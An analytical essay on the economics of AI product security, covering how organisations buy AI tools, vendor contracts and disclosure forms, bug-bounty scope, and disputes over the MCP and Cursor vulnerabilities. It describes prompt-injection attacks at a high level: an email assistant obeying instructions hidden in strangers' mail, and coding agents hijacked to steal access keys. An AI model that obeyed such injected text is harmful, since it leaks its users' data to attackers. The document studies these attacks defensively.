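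There is some evidence that developers overlook real dangers. Rao and colleagues compared the risks listed on model cards with incidents reported in the news. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, made up 22% of the incidents but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned. For privacy and security, the shares were 8% and 3%. They call these gaps blind spots. But developers might leave out risks they know about because the risks seem obvious or would put people off, and journalists may be more likely to cover a faked video than a model that works poorly in Welsh.

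Some information about prompt injection may be withheld from buyers, while other information may not exist at all. A developer can withhold its test results, and it may be that nobody has measured how often attacks would succeed against the wholesaler's assistant. Publishing the developer's results would help the wholesaler compare models, but only testing the assistant itself would show how often attacks succeed against it.

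An AI vendor that expects bad test results has a reason not to test. If it tests and finds a flaw, it must either pay for repairs or keep quiet about a known flaw. If it never tests, it can truthfully tell a customer that it knows of no problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which argues that secrecy makes AI companies' safety claims hard to verify, cites research on a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. That research found that the way the industry was governed encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

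This also makes unraveling less likely. Buyers can assume the worst about a silent vendor only if they are confident that it has results to hide. If many vendors have never tested their products, one whose product failed testing can stay silent without standing out.

Cobalt's testers had reported every open flaw in its records to the customer, so customers did not leave the flaws unfixed out of ignorance. When the customer was a vendor, it knew about a serious flaw that buyers of its product probably could not see.

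## How organisations buy AI

One company buys an AI product with a known flaw because nobody there has heard of the flaw, and better information might have stopped the purchase. Another asks about the flaw, gets no useful answer, and buys anyway because it cannot make the vendor cooperate. A third understands the danger, decides the product is worth it, and would change its mind only if the product became less useful or the harm became more expensive.

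These purchases look the same from outside and differ only in their steps, from when somebody first wants the product to when the contract comes up for renewal. The most detailed evidence on those steps comes from American cities. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to build AI, so they depended on vendors. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, and most of the cities were large. Smaller cities probably do worse, since their employees more often said they felt behind.

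### Deciding that AI is needed

Organisations often commit to AI before anyone has examined a particular product. In a survey for its 2026 report, Cobalt found that 97% of security professionals were adding AI to their software and services. The share who felt able to keep up with the security implications had fallen from 64% to 51% in a year, while the share who wanted a "strategic pause" to prepare their defences against AI-driven threats had risen from 48% to 61%. Cobalt calls such a pause unrealistic given the pressure to adopt AI.

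These answers show that many security staff are uneasy, but not who is applying the pressure, which could come from a board, customers or a rival's new feature. The pause respondents wanted was to prepare for attackers who use AI, which is different from a pause in buying AI.

A better explanation for why managers and security staff disagree may be that they have different beliefs about whether flaws get fixed on time. In the same survey, 57% of senior executives believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the work agreed. An executive who thinks flaws get fixed on time will see less danger in buying a flawed product.

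The person who chooses a tool may also not be the one who pays when it fails. Suppose the wholesaler's sales department wants the email assistant. It would save the department $20,000 of work a year and cost it $8,000, for a gain of $12,000. But the legal and IT budgets would bear the expected losses from leaks, which are $15,000 a year. The purchase looks excellent to the manager who proposes it, but the company as a whole loses $3,000, and that figure excludes the restaurant owner's losses.

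### Routes around the reviewers

Cities usually ask vendors for proposals before making an expensive purchase. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees scored each proposal on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. This process is slow, but it gives specialists several chances to raise a known risk before the city signs a contract. They can put a question in the request for proposals, add a criterion to the scorecard or insist on a contract term.

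Johnson and colleagues conclude that most of the AI cities acquire never goes through the formal procurement process. Employees can buy a cheap subscription with a government purchasing card, sign up for a free service or accept a donation. They can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without adding terms of their own. The researchers interviewed nineteen people but did not count purchases, so the study can't establish what share takes each route. But the reason they give is convincing. Cities decide how closely to check a purchase mainly by its price, and many AI tools cost little or nothing.

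A procurement director explained that spending thresholds exist to "triage risk". Price is a poor guide to the risk of software that reads confidential documents, though it is a reasonable one for school buses, because a city that buys a fleet of bad ones loses a lot of money. One city employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. Price would also be a poor guide if a manager at the wholesaler bought ten subscriptions to the email assistant on a company card. Someone in IT who knew about prompt injection might learn of the purchase only afterwards.

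A city can also acquire AI without buying it, when a vendor adds it to software the city already uses. Six of the 19 interviewees described trouble switching off such features. No one had compared vendors or asked about the features' flaws, because there had been no decision to buy them.

Cities can close these routes. One city sent every vendor deal, including donations, through a central review. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools, but only if employees submit them. In one city, an official was fairly confident of catching every AI system because the review ran inside a purchasing system that staff had used for years.

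### What vendors tell buyers who ask

Even a formal review can miss a well-known weakness. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give people false information. The risk was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor, and interviewees said vendors often left out basic facts unless someone asked. The usual checks on new software cover security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers tend to assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended, so they have no standard question about how often a product is wrong.

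Vendors refused to answer questions from other cities, citing intellectual property. The questions included whether a product was less accurate for some demographic groups and whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data. When vendors did supply figures, employees couldn't always judge them. A privacy specialist said her department asked for a model's R-squared value, a measure of how well its predictions fit the data, but couldn't tell whether the value was good.

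The outcome depended partly on whether reviewers could block a purchase. An IT director the researchers call Rebecca rejected a product because its vendor said basic performance information was "proprietary", an answer her city's policy did not allow. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Those reviewers knew enough to be worried, but they lacked leverage over their own colleagues as well as over the vendor.

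The interviews give only the buyers' side. Some vendors were helpful, including one that was open about its drones' limitations, which let a city avoid flying them where they were inaccurate. The best source on vendors' reasons is *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of a form called the AI FactSheet. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, and has 23 open-ended questions about how a vendor built and tested its product. The researchers examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

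Two researchers scored the forms on a three-point scale. Sixteen of the 39 got full marks for explaining what the product was for and where it should not be used. But 22 got the lowest mark on training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a way to measure performance but gave no figure. None of the vendors that reported results used a public test, so buyers could not compare them. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and another a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which would be useful to know but does not measure errors in the reports.

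Vendors gave several reasons for holding back information. They expected anything they told a government to become public under freedom of information laws, which would let competitors read it. One described its methods as "our edge". Many had also built their products on another company's model and could not see how the developer had trained it. Some treated the form as advertising, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. A vendor's representative wanted "any exposure, especially for small companies". Some buyers encouraged this. One official cared only about how a product would solve the agency's problem, not how it worked.

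These reasons explain missing information about methods and training data much better than they explain missing performance results. A vendor that publishes its methods may well help a rival, but an error rate reveals little about how the product works. A vendor that can't see the developer's training data can still test its own finished product. When performance results are missing, the vendor more likely never measured them, or measured them and disliked the results.

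Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. One official recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect the agency to use the answer against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. They suggest combining the forms with trials, independent audits and the experiences of other governments that have bought the product.

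That is a sensible use for a weak document. However, the researchers did not measure whether these conversations led vendors to reveal more or cities to buy safer products. They had also volunteered in the coalition, so they may have been inclined to view its form favourably. Such conversations require an official with time and some technical knowledge. The cities that most need help have the fewest such people, and the wholesaler has none.

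Private companies seem to accept even less evidence. In Cobalt's survey, 86% of organisations deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing, although 75% rank third-party software as a top risk (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*). The 86% figure covers all kinds of software, so the share for AI could be higher or lower.

Other Cobalt surveys seem to contradict the 86% figure. In one, 58% of respondents said they required penetration test reports from third parties to validate software. *Why Software Supply Chain Security Is a Systemic Risk to Business* describes another, in which 40% required their software vendors to have such tests done. If 58% require reports and 86% deploy tools without proof, at least 44% must do both. Most likely, companies demand evidence for some purchases but not others, as cities do. The 86% would then mean that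 most organisations have at least one unproven tool, which is less alarming than the figure sounds. Cobalt sells these tests and gains from the more alarming reading.

### Who pays under the contract

A buyer who can't find out how risky a product is might still be protected if the vendor promised to pay for any damage. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023) compared the standard terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI and found that the customer instead promises to cover the developer's losses if someone brings a claim, which is known as an indemnity.

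| Term | Developers that used it, out of five |
|---|---|
| Service sold "as is", with no warranty of quality or accuracy | 5 |
| No liability for most types of damages | 5 |
| Liability capped at $200 or less, or at the price paid | 4 |
| Indemnity if the customer broke the terms | 4 |
| Indemnity for claims about the customer's own content or data | 2 |
| Indemnity for any claim arising from use of the model | 1 |

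The institute's commentary says all five capped their liability, but its table shows a cap for only four. Anthropic's indemnity was the broadest and applied even if the customer had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI's terms excluded liability for indirect losses even if the company had "been advised of the possibility of such damages". This wording is common in contracts, but it matters when a risk has already been demonstrated. Under such a term, telling the developer about a flaw does not by itself make it liable for the indirect losses the flaw later causes.

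Suppose the wholesaler pays $5,000 a year for its assistant under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at that amount. If a leak then costs the wholesaler $200,000, it can recover at most 2.5% of its loss, and less if the contract excludes indirect losses such as departing customers. The vendor may be unable to recover much from the developer either, if it accepted similar terms. Capping liability reduces the share of the harm that each seller bears, which weakens its incentive to fix the flaw. The cap doesn't bind the restaurant owner, because she hasn't signed a contract. But if she sued the developer, a broad indemnity in its contract with the vendor could make the vendor pay.

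The contracts suggested that small companies would not get guarantees from the AI developers that supply them. The institute was responding to people who argued that the EU could limit its rules to companies that sell finished AI products, because those companies would then demand such guarantees. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on developers, but anyone can check the contracts' wording.

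There is a case for some of these terms. A developer that charges a few dollars for access can't foresee every use of its model or see which files a customer has connected to it. If it had to insure every customer against every loss, careful customers would pay for the mistakes of careless ones. This argument is much weaker for a flaw the developer already knows about and could reduce at little expense.

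The terms in the table are three years old. Developers revise their standard terms, and large customers can negotiate their own, so a buyer in 2026 needs to check whether its contract matches them, preferably before it signs. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall. After harms appeared, three employees regretted what they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

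Cities that negotiate their AI contracts can use an addendum written by the GovAI Coalition, which requires vendors to remedy AI incidents and let the city monitor the system's performance. Most of the cities planned to use only selected parts of the coalition's templates. The addendum doesn't help when a city buys a tool by card, because the city then accepts the vendor's terms as they stand.

### What the largest buyers can demand

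The US federal government has far more bargaining power than a city, and it began to use that power in late 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, issued a contract clause for language models that took effect on 19 October. It did so through a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that applies until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

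The clause covers chatbots, agents and AI-enabled office tools that handle government data, so it would apply if a federal agency bought the email assistant. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The contractor must report a serious breach of the clause within 72 hours. It has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, makes its output more biased or degrades its performance. The government can run its own automated tests for safety, truthfulness and bias, and can suspend use of the model at any time.

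A wholesaler could not get terms like these, but even these terms don't cover every flaw. According to Will, the seven-day duty applies to changes that make the product worse. If an assistant has obeyed strangers' emails since its first day, that flaw is not a change, so this duty would not require the vendor to disclose it. The agency would have to find the flaw with its own tests, which takes staff and expertise.

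Vendors also bargained over the text. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft. They objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to a set of "unbiased AI principles". The final version mostly drops that phrase and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. It applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and it caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system at 25% of the order when the government ends the contract for cause. The government got stronger terms on suspending a model, which the June draft had allowed only until the vendor dealt with the problem.

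*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice. The changes show that even the federal government does not dictate its terms, but they don't prove that the vendors won, since the narrower wording may simply make the clause workable.

A powerful buyer may also have priorities other than security. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI in support of President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Vendors will work hardest on the problems their largest customers check for, which may not be the ones most likely to hurt someone.

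### Renewal and the cost of leaving

Buyers often know no more about a product when its contract comes up for renewal than when they bought it, even though they have used it. Vendors frequently gave cities no performance results after deployment. One city had to create its own measures to find out whether its gunshot detection system still worked. Many city employees thought monitoring performance was the vendor's job, but a vendor has little reason to report bad results shortly before a customer decides whether to renew.

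Switching to a safer product later also costs more than choosing it at the start. Suppose a rival assistant has the same price and features as the wholesaler's but would cut the wholesaler's expected losses from leaks by $3,000 a year. Before the first purchase, choosing the safer one would have cost nothing extra. A year later, the wholesaler would have to spend $12,000 to retrain staff and reconnect its files, which would take four years to recover. If it expects to replace the software sooner than that, it would do better to stay, even though it now knows about the flaw. The vendor can work this out too, and has less reason to fix the flaw for customers who are unlikely to leave.

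Some products are easy to drop. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Products embedded in systems that an organisation needs every day are harder to replace. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one AI model in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company with fewer engineers might need longer.

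### Buying despite a warning

DoorDash gave its estimate to a congressional investigation of American companies that wanted to use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, despite having been warned about them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the resulting joint report, by their Republican chairmen, in November 2026. It examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

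Buyers choose the models because they are cheap, can be adapted to a company's own needs, and perform nearly as well as the leading American systems. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", Fortune (2026) reported. The chairmen acknowledged these advantages in a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), and their report concludes that no American open-weight model offers the same combination.

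Some companies use Chinese models for far more than experiments. Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Yet neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, IANS reported, so spending figures are a poor guide to how widely companies use these models. A rule that sends only large purchases to reviewers would miss free downloads of these models, just as it would miss a city's free transcription tool.

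The chairmen's security objection combines several risks, and the evidence for them differs. They warn that the models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is possible and hard for a buyer to rule out, but it is more a reason for suspicion than a demonstrated flaw. A more familiar worry is that customers' data could be sent to China. The committees accept that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces that risk.

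The evidence that the models help attackers is firmer. The House Homeland Security Committee report says that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But attackers can download that model whether or not DoorDash uses a Chinese one, so a buyer's refusal would do little to reduce the danger, which comes from what developers release.

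The chairmen also advocate a national effort to build American alternatives, and the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced their findings under a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted". The companies the chairmen criticise may still be better placed than most to take the risk, because all three have engineers who can test a model before using it. A small business that copies their choice may have nobody to do that, and Chinese developers have published safety results for very few of their models.

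The chairmen's most persuasive argument is about dependence. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 a House committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Each carrier may have judged its own interests correctly, but Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace the equipment, which left taxpayers paying much of the cost.

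## How vendors handle outside reports

Most buyers can't test an AI product thoroughly, but academics, security companies and hobbyists often do so on their own initiative. Their findings help buyers only if the vendor acts on them or the finders publish them.

Suppose a researcher discovers that the wholesaler's email assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming mail. Once she has found a channel for her report, someone checks whether it is in scope, meaning the vendor has agreed to consider flaws of that kind. If it is, staff reproduce the flaw and rate its severity, which affects how soon engineers work on it and how much the vendor pays her. The flaw may get a public identifier, usually a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that security teams can check whether their software has the flaw. After the fix, the vendor or the researcher publishes an account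 so that customers know to update.

A vendor can close a report by ruling the flaw out of scope, however serious it is, or by replying that the product is working as expected. Even if the researcher has described the product's behavior correctly, nobody then rates the flaw, no engineer works on it, and customers hear of it only if the researcher publishes.

Closing reports early can also make a vendor's record look better. If a vendor receives 100 valid reports and fixes 40, its resolution rate is 40%. If it rules 50 of the other 60 out of scope, the rate rises to 40 out of 50, or 80%, even though the product is no safer.

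### What disclosure policies accept

Piao and colleagues took their 264 AI vendors from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner. Ninety-six of the vendors (36%) had no channel for reports, not even an email address for security problems. Another 40% offered rewards, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. Just 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

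The table shows how many policies explicitly accept or exclude some of the main types of flaw. Model extraction means copying a developer's model by questioning it, and hallucination means a model stating something false as fact.

| Type of flaw | Policies that address it | Policies that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
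| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These numbers are so small that if two more vendors accepted jailbreaks, the share would rise from 27% to 45%. Piao and colleagues give 17% for hallucination in their introduction, but by their own counts it is one policy in seven, or about 14%. Ten of the 264 vendors (about 4%) have policies that expressly accept reports of prompt injection, and three (about 1%) have policies that accept jailbreaks. More vendors may accept such reports in practice, because a policy that never mentions AI doesn't rule them out.

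Vendors were more interested in reports of flaws that hurt them. A stolen model costs its developer money, while a false answer usually harms the user. This is consistent with firms counting only their own share of the harm. A more innocent explanation is that a vendor can easily tell whether someone has read another customer's files, whereas people can argue for weeks about whether an answer was harmful. Policies that described AI flaws by their result, such as access to data, accepted them 91% of the time. So a researcher who uses a prompt injection to read another customer's files may do better to report the access than the injection.

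Vendors gave various reasons in their policies for excluding flaws. Eight said the flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that such flaws were hard to reproduce, and four that the risk was low. Only two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Most of these exclusions therefore rested on a judgement that the flaw didn't matter enough.

Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only "a user's own session". That is a fair reason to ignore a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear at the user, but not one that makes it explain how to build a weapon, because the victim would be someone else. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that Google should probably reward jailbreaks that produce dangerous information.

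### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups, one of which is the 46 "proactive" vendors that explain how they handle AI flaws. Nine of these 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports. Another 29 just add AI to their existing rules, and the remaining eight send people to a separate channel that pays nothing.

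The 115 "silent" vendors have rules that don't mention AI, but they may still fix AI flaws. The coding tool Cursor, for example, was in this group and had already patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

The 103 "restrictive" vendors are the 96 with no channel and the seven that expressly refuse AI reports. The label suits the seven better, because a young company without a security address may never have thought about the matter, but a researcher with an AI flaw to report has no channel for it in either case. The groups also don't quite match the earlier count of 48 vendors said to mention AI flaws, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven refusals add up to 53.

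Some of these policies have changed. OpenAI was among the eight that used a separate, unpaid channel, and its policy called misleading output "strictly out of scope". In March 2026 it launched a second reward programme for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the new programme covers prompt injection by third parties, and staff can pass reports between the two programmes. A researcher who picks the wrong one should therefore not have to start again.

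Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors (319 in another part of the study), from a public database that ran to the end of 2024. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), which accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

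The mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. The database depends heavily on press coverage, and journalists will hear about a chatbot's racist answer sooner than about a quiet theft of data. A channel built for security flaws may also be a poor fit for discrimination, because it often shows up only across thousands of answers. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track such problems through a dedicated channel and let outside researchers study the data, even if the problems stay out of scope.

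### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a company's system without permission can break computer crime laws or the product's terms of use. Some vendors therefore promise, in a "safe harbour" clause, not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of this clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. That is about 54 vendors, a fifth of the whole sample.

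Even a good clause protecting researchers waives only the vendor's own right to sue. A researcher who attacks a vendor's email assistant, for example, is also attacking the model it runs on, and the model's developer may not have waived its right to sue her.

An outside researcher may not know which tests a vendor's rules allow. One policy banned "Any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which might cover any attack that works. Among the policies that didn't mention AI but told researchers to obey the law, three-quarters named no particular law. A cautious researcher could reasonably decide to test something else, or to say nothing about what she has found.

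### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and databases. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to a foundation a year later. But Anthropic still maintains the official software kits that other companies build on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

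In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that products built with these kits could let attackers run commands on other people's machines. The kits can start a local program from a command in a product's settings, and they don't restrict what the command does. A stranger who can influence that setting may be able to take over the machine. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes successful tests on six live services.

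OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Anthropic replied that the design "does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reported that Anthropic also told OX the issue was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. Anthropic later updated its guidance to urge caution with this feature and say developers are responsible for securing their own code. These replies reached the public through OX, so they may leave out part of Anthropic's reasoning.

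Other companies gave OX similar answers. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, said that an application's author must check input from untrusted sources. Google called the problem in its own coding tool a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.

Anthropic's position makes sense when a user chooses to run a bad program. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local program can already do what it likes "by virtue of being run". But OX described cases in which a stranger chose the command. The point about user approval is a reasonable answer for most of the coding tools OX tested, where the attack needed some action by the user. It doesn't work for Windsurf, where OX found that the attack needed no user action, or for web applications that let an attacker submit the setting directly.

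OX overstated its own case too. It asked Anthropic to limit the kits to approved commands and said this would "instantly" protect everyone downstream. But products would first have to adopt the new kits, and OX had bypassed lists of approved commands in two products, according to diyhaven858's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, considers the report worth reading but its headline broader than the technical finding. OX also sells security software, and the same post advertises new features that detect the problem. These points don't disprove the flaw, but they are a reason to doubt that one easy change would have removed it.

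Repairs have been uneven. OX's list marks three of its ten entries as patched, six as reported and one as having a warning. Early coverage in Tom's Hardware listed DocsGPT, one of the three, as still unpatched, so at least some work continued after publication. The foundation that now runs MCP has announced the protocol's largest revision since its launch, with stronger security, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Agentic AI Foundation Updates Core Features of the Model Context Protocol*. It is unclear whether the revision changed the disputed default.

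### Seven months at Cursor

The dispute at Cursor was about a much more ordinary flaw. On Windows, Cursor could run a malicious program hidden in a project folder as soon as a developer opened the folder. The attack did not involve fooling an AI model, and software makers had known for years how to prevent this type of flaw.

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and reported it that day. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives this timeline. An automated step at Cursor failed, and Mindgard heard nothing until 15 January, when Cursor's head of security invited it to use the company's private reward programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for vendors. The next day the programme closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it after reproducing the flaw. Mindgard asked Cursor for updates four times between February and April and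 got no answer. It warned HackerOne on 1 June that it would go public, and published the details on 14 July. By its count, Cursor had released at least 197 new versions in the meantime.

Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) defends the decision on the grounds that customers choose which folders, tools and outside content to bring into Cursor, so attacks that depend on malicious material already being there generally fall outside the company's reward programme. Cursor also pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows, and that customers could turn on a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. But it accepted blame for not answering Mindgard promptly.

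Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that the setting was off by default and that restricted mode disabled the AI features people use Cursor for. Developers also open unfamiliar folders every day and expect to read the contents, not run them. Mindgard's best point was that the scope of a reward programme determines only who gets paid, so a vendor can decline to pay for a report and still fix the flaw.

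Cursor eventually fixed the flaw. In an August update to its statement, it said that the planted program no longer runs and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The fix is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger was mainly for customers to manage, since Cursor removed it by changing its own software. The update also means that readers don't have to rely on Mindgard, which had a commercial interest in the story.

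Publication may not have caused the repair. Press reports quoted Cursor as saying it had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard's post. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, however, quotes a spokesperson who said only "we are addressing this". Mindgard had announced six weeks earlier that it intended to publish, so the threat of publication could still have prompted the repair.

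The flaw got its public identifier on 17 July, with a severity of 8.8 out of ten, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) shows that the record came from VulnCheck, an outside security firm. Cursor's slow communication inconvenienced a paying customer, NIEREIN, who wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that their security team had paused the use of Cursor and could find no official confirmation of a fix. Cursor confirmed the fix in the same discussion and called the criticism "fair feedback".

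Vendors can accept a report of a flaw without telling their customers about it. The researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and steal access keys. All three companies paid Guan, but none issued an advisory or a public identifier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, so people using older versions were not warned. ThreatCluster reported that Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of ten for severity and paid $100.

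Cursor handled another report much better. In February 2026, while Mindgard was waiting for an answer, Cursor fixed a flaw in the way its AI agent worked with project files. The details became public two months later, according to VibecodedThis, a site about AI coding tools. The vulnerability tracker Intruder lists the flaw's severity as 9.9 and says it was fixed in version 2.5. Customers who kept their software up to date were therefore protected before most attackers could read about the flaw. Cursor evidently had engineers who could deal with a serious report, so the decision that Mindgard's report was out of scope, perhaps together with the failed automation, is a more likely reason for how it was handled than a general lack of skill.

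### When "expected behaviour" is a fair answer

Vendors have to reject many reports because many are bad. The security team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that the share of reports submitted for rewards that described genuine flaws fell from more than 15% to below 5% by 2025, as people sent in reports written by AI. According to TechSpot, the team had been complaining about the problem since early 2024. The drop meant that staff had to read more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven.

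A common kind of bad report starts by assuming that the attacker has already broken in. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, defnull complains of reports that break the software's basic assumptions and then present the obvious consequences as new flaws. Vendors are right to answer these with "expected behaviour". Cursor makes the same argument about malicious folders, but it is weaker there because the attacker only needs to get a developer to open a downloaded project. A useful report shows how a stranger could get into the position the attack requires, as Mindgard's did.

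Strict limits on reports can also shut out good ones. Bynario, a team of seven, reported eight flaws to Apple in one year. The next year it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, but when it tried to report five of them, Apple's new quota at first blocked it. AI is increasing the number of both real and worthless findings, so a vendor that simply caps submissions will turn away some of each.

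Vendors are also right that developers who build on their tools have some responsibilities, because the maker of a general-purpose toolkit can't know which settings a particular product will expose to strangers. OX replied that nobody can expect "tens of thousands of implementers" to find and fix the same flaw independently. Its own list supports this, since only three of the ten entries have patches.

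Changing an unsafe default in a software kit can take more or less total work than leaving each company to work around it. Suppose 10,000 companies use the kit, and each needs four hours to learn about the problem and work around it. That is 40,000 hours if they all do it, and if a tenth never hear about the problem, 1,000 products stay exposed. Changing the kit might take its maintainer 2,000 hours and each company half an hour to install, or 7,000 hours in total. But if the change also broke 1,000 legitimate products that each took 40 hours to repair, the total would be 47,000 hours. The dispute over MCP therefore depends largely on how many legitimate uses a restriction would break. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggested the flaw wasn't easy to fix without breaking functions.

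The maintainer has little reason to find out. Like the developer in Tsoy's model, it would pay for the work (here, the 2,000 hours) while other companies got much of the benefit.

Prompt injection gives vendors their strongest argument for turning reports away, because blocking one malicious message leaves countless other wordings available. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* compares these messages to malware. Security companies share new malware samples publicly and immediately, and nobody treats each sample as a separate flaw in Windows. The post recommends that researchers share successful prompts the same way and save private reports for flaws in the design of a company's agent.

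That division is sensible, and under it the vendor of the email assistant could fairly decline to open a new case for every message that fools the model. The vendor would still have to answer a report that the assistant can open shared files while reading a stranger's email, because the vendor chose to allow that and could reverse the decision.

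## What happens to findings inside a company

After a vendor accepts a report or its own testers find a flaw, the finding still has to reach somebody who can change the product. It can go unaddressed even if nobody hides it. It may arrive after the product is finished, when changes are expensive. Testers who have no say over the release may report it to a manager who is rewarded for launches. Or the people who understood it may have moved to other teams.

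### Testing a finished product

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release.

A fix can cost more once a product is finished. Suppose a change to the email assistant would save its vendor $1 million in expected harm. The change costs $200,000 while the assistant is still being designed. Once the assistant is finished, engineers must rebuild part of it for $900,000, and the delay costs another $300,000. The vendor would have gained a net $800,000 by making the change during design, but would now lose $200,000.

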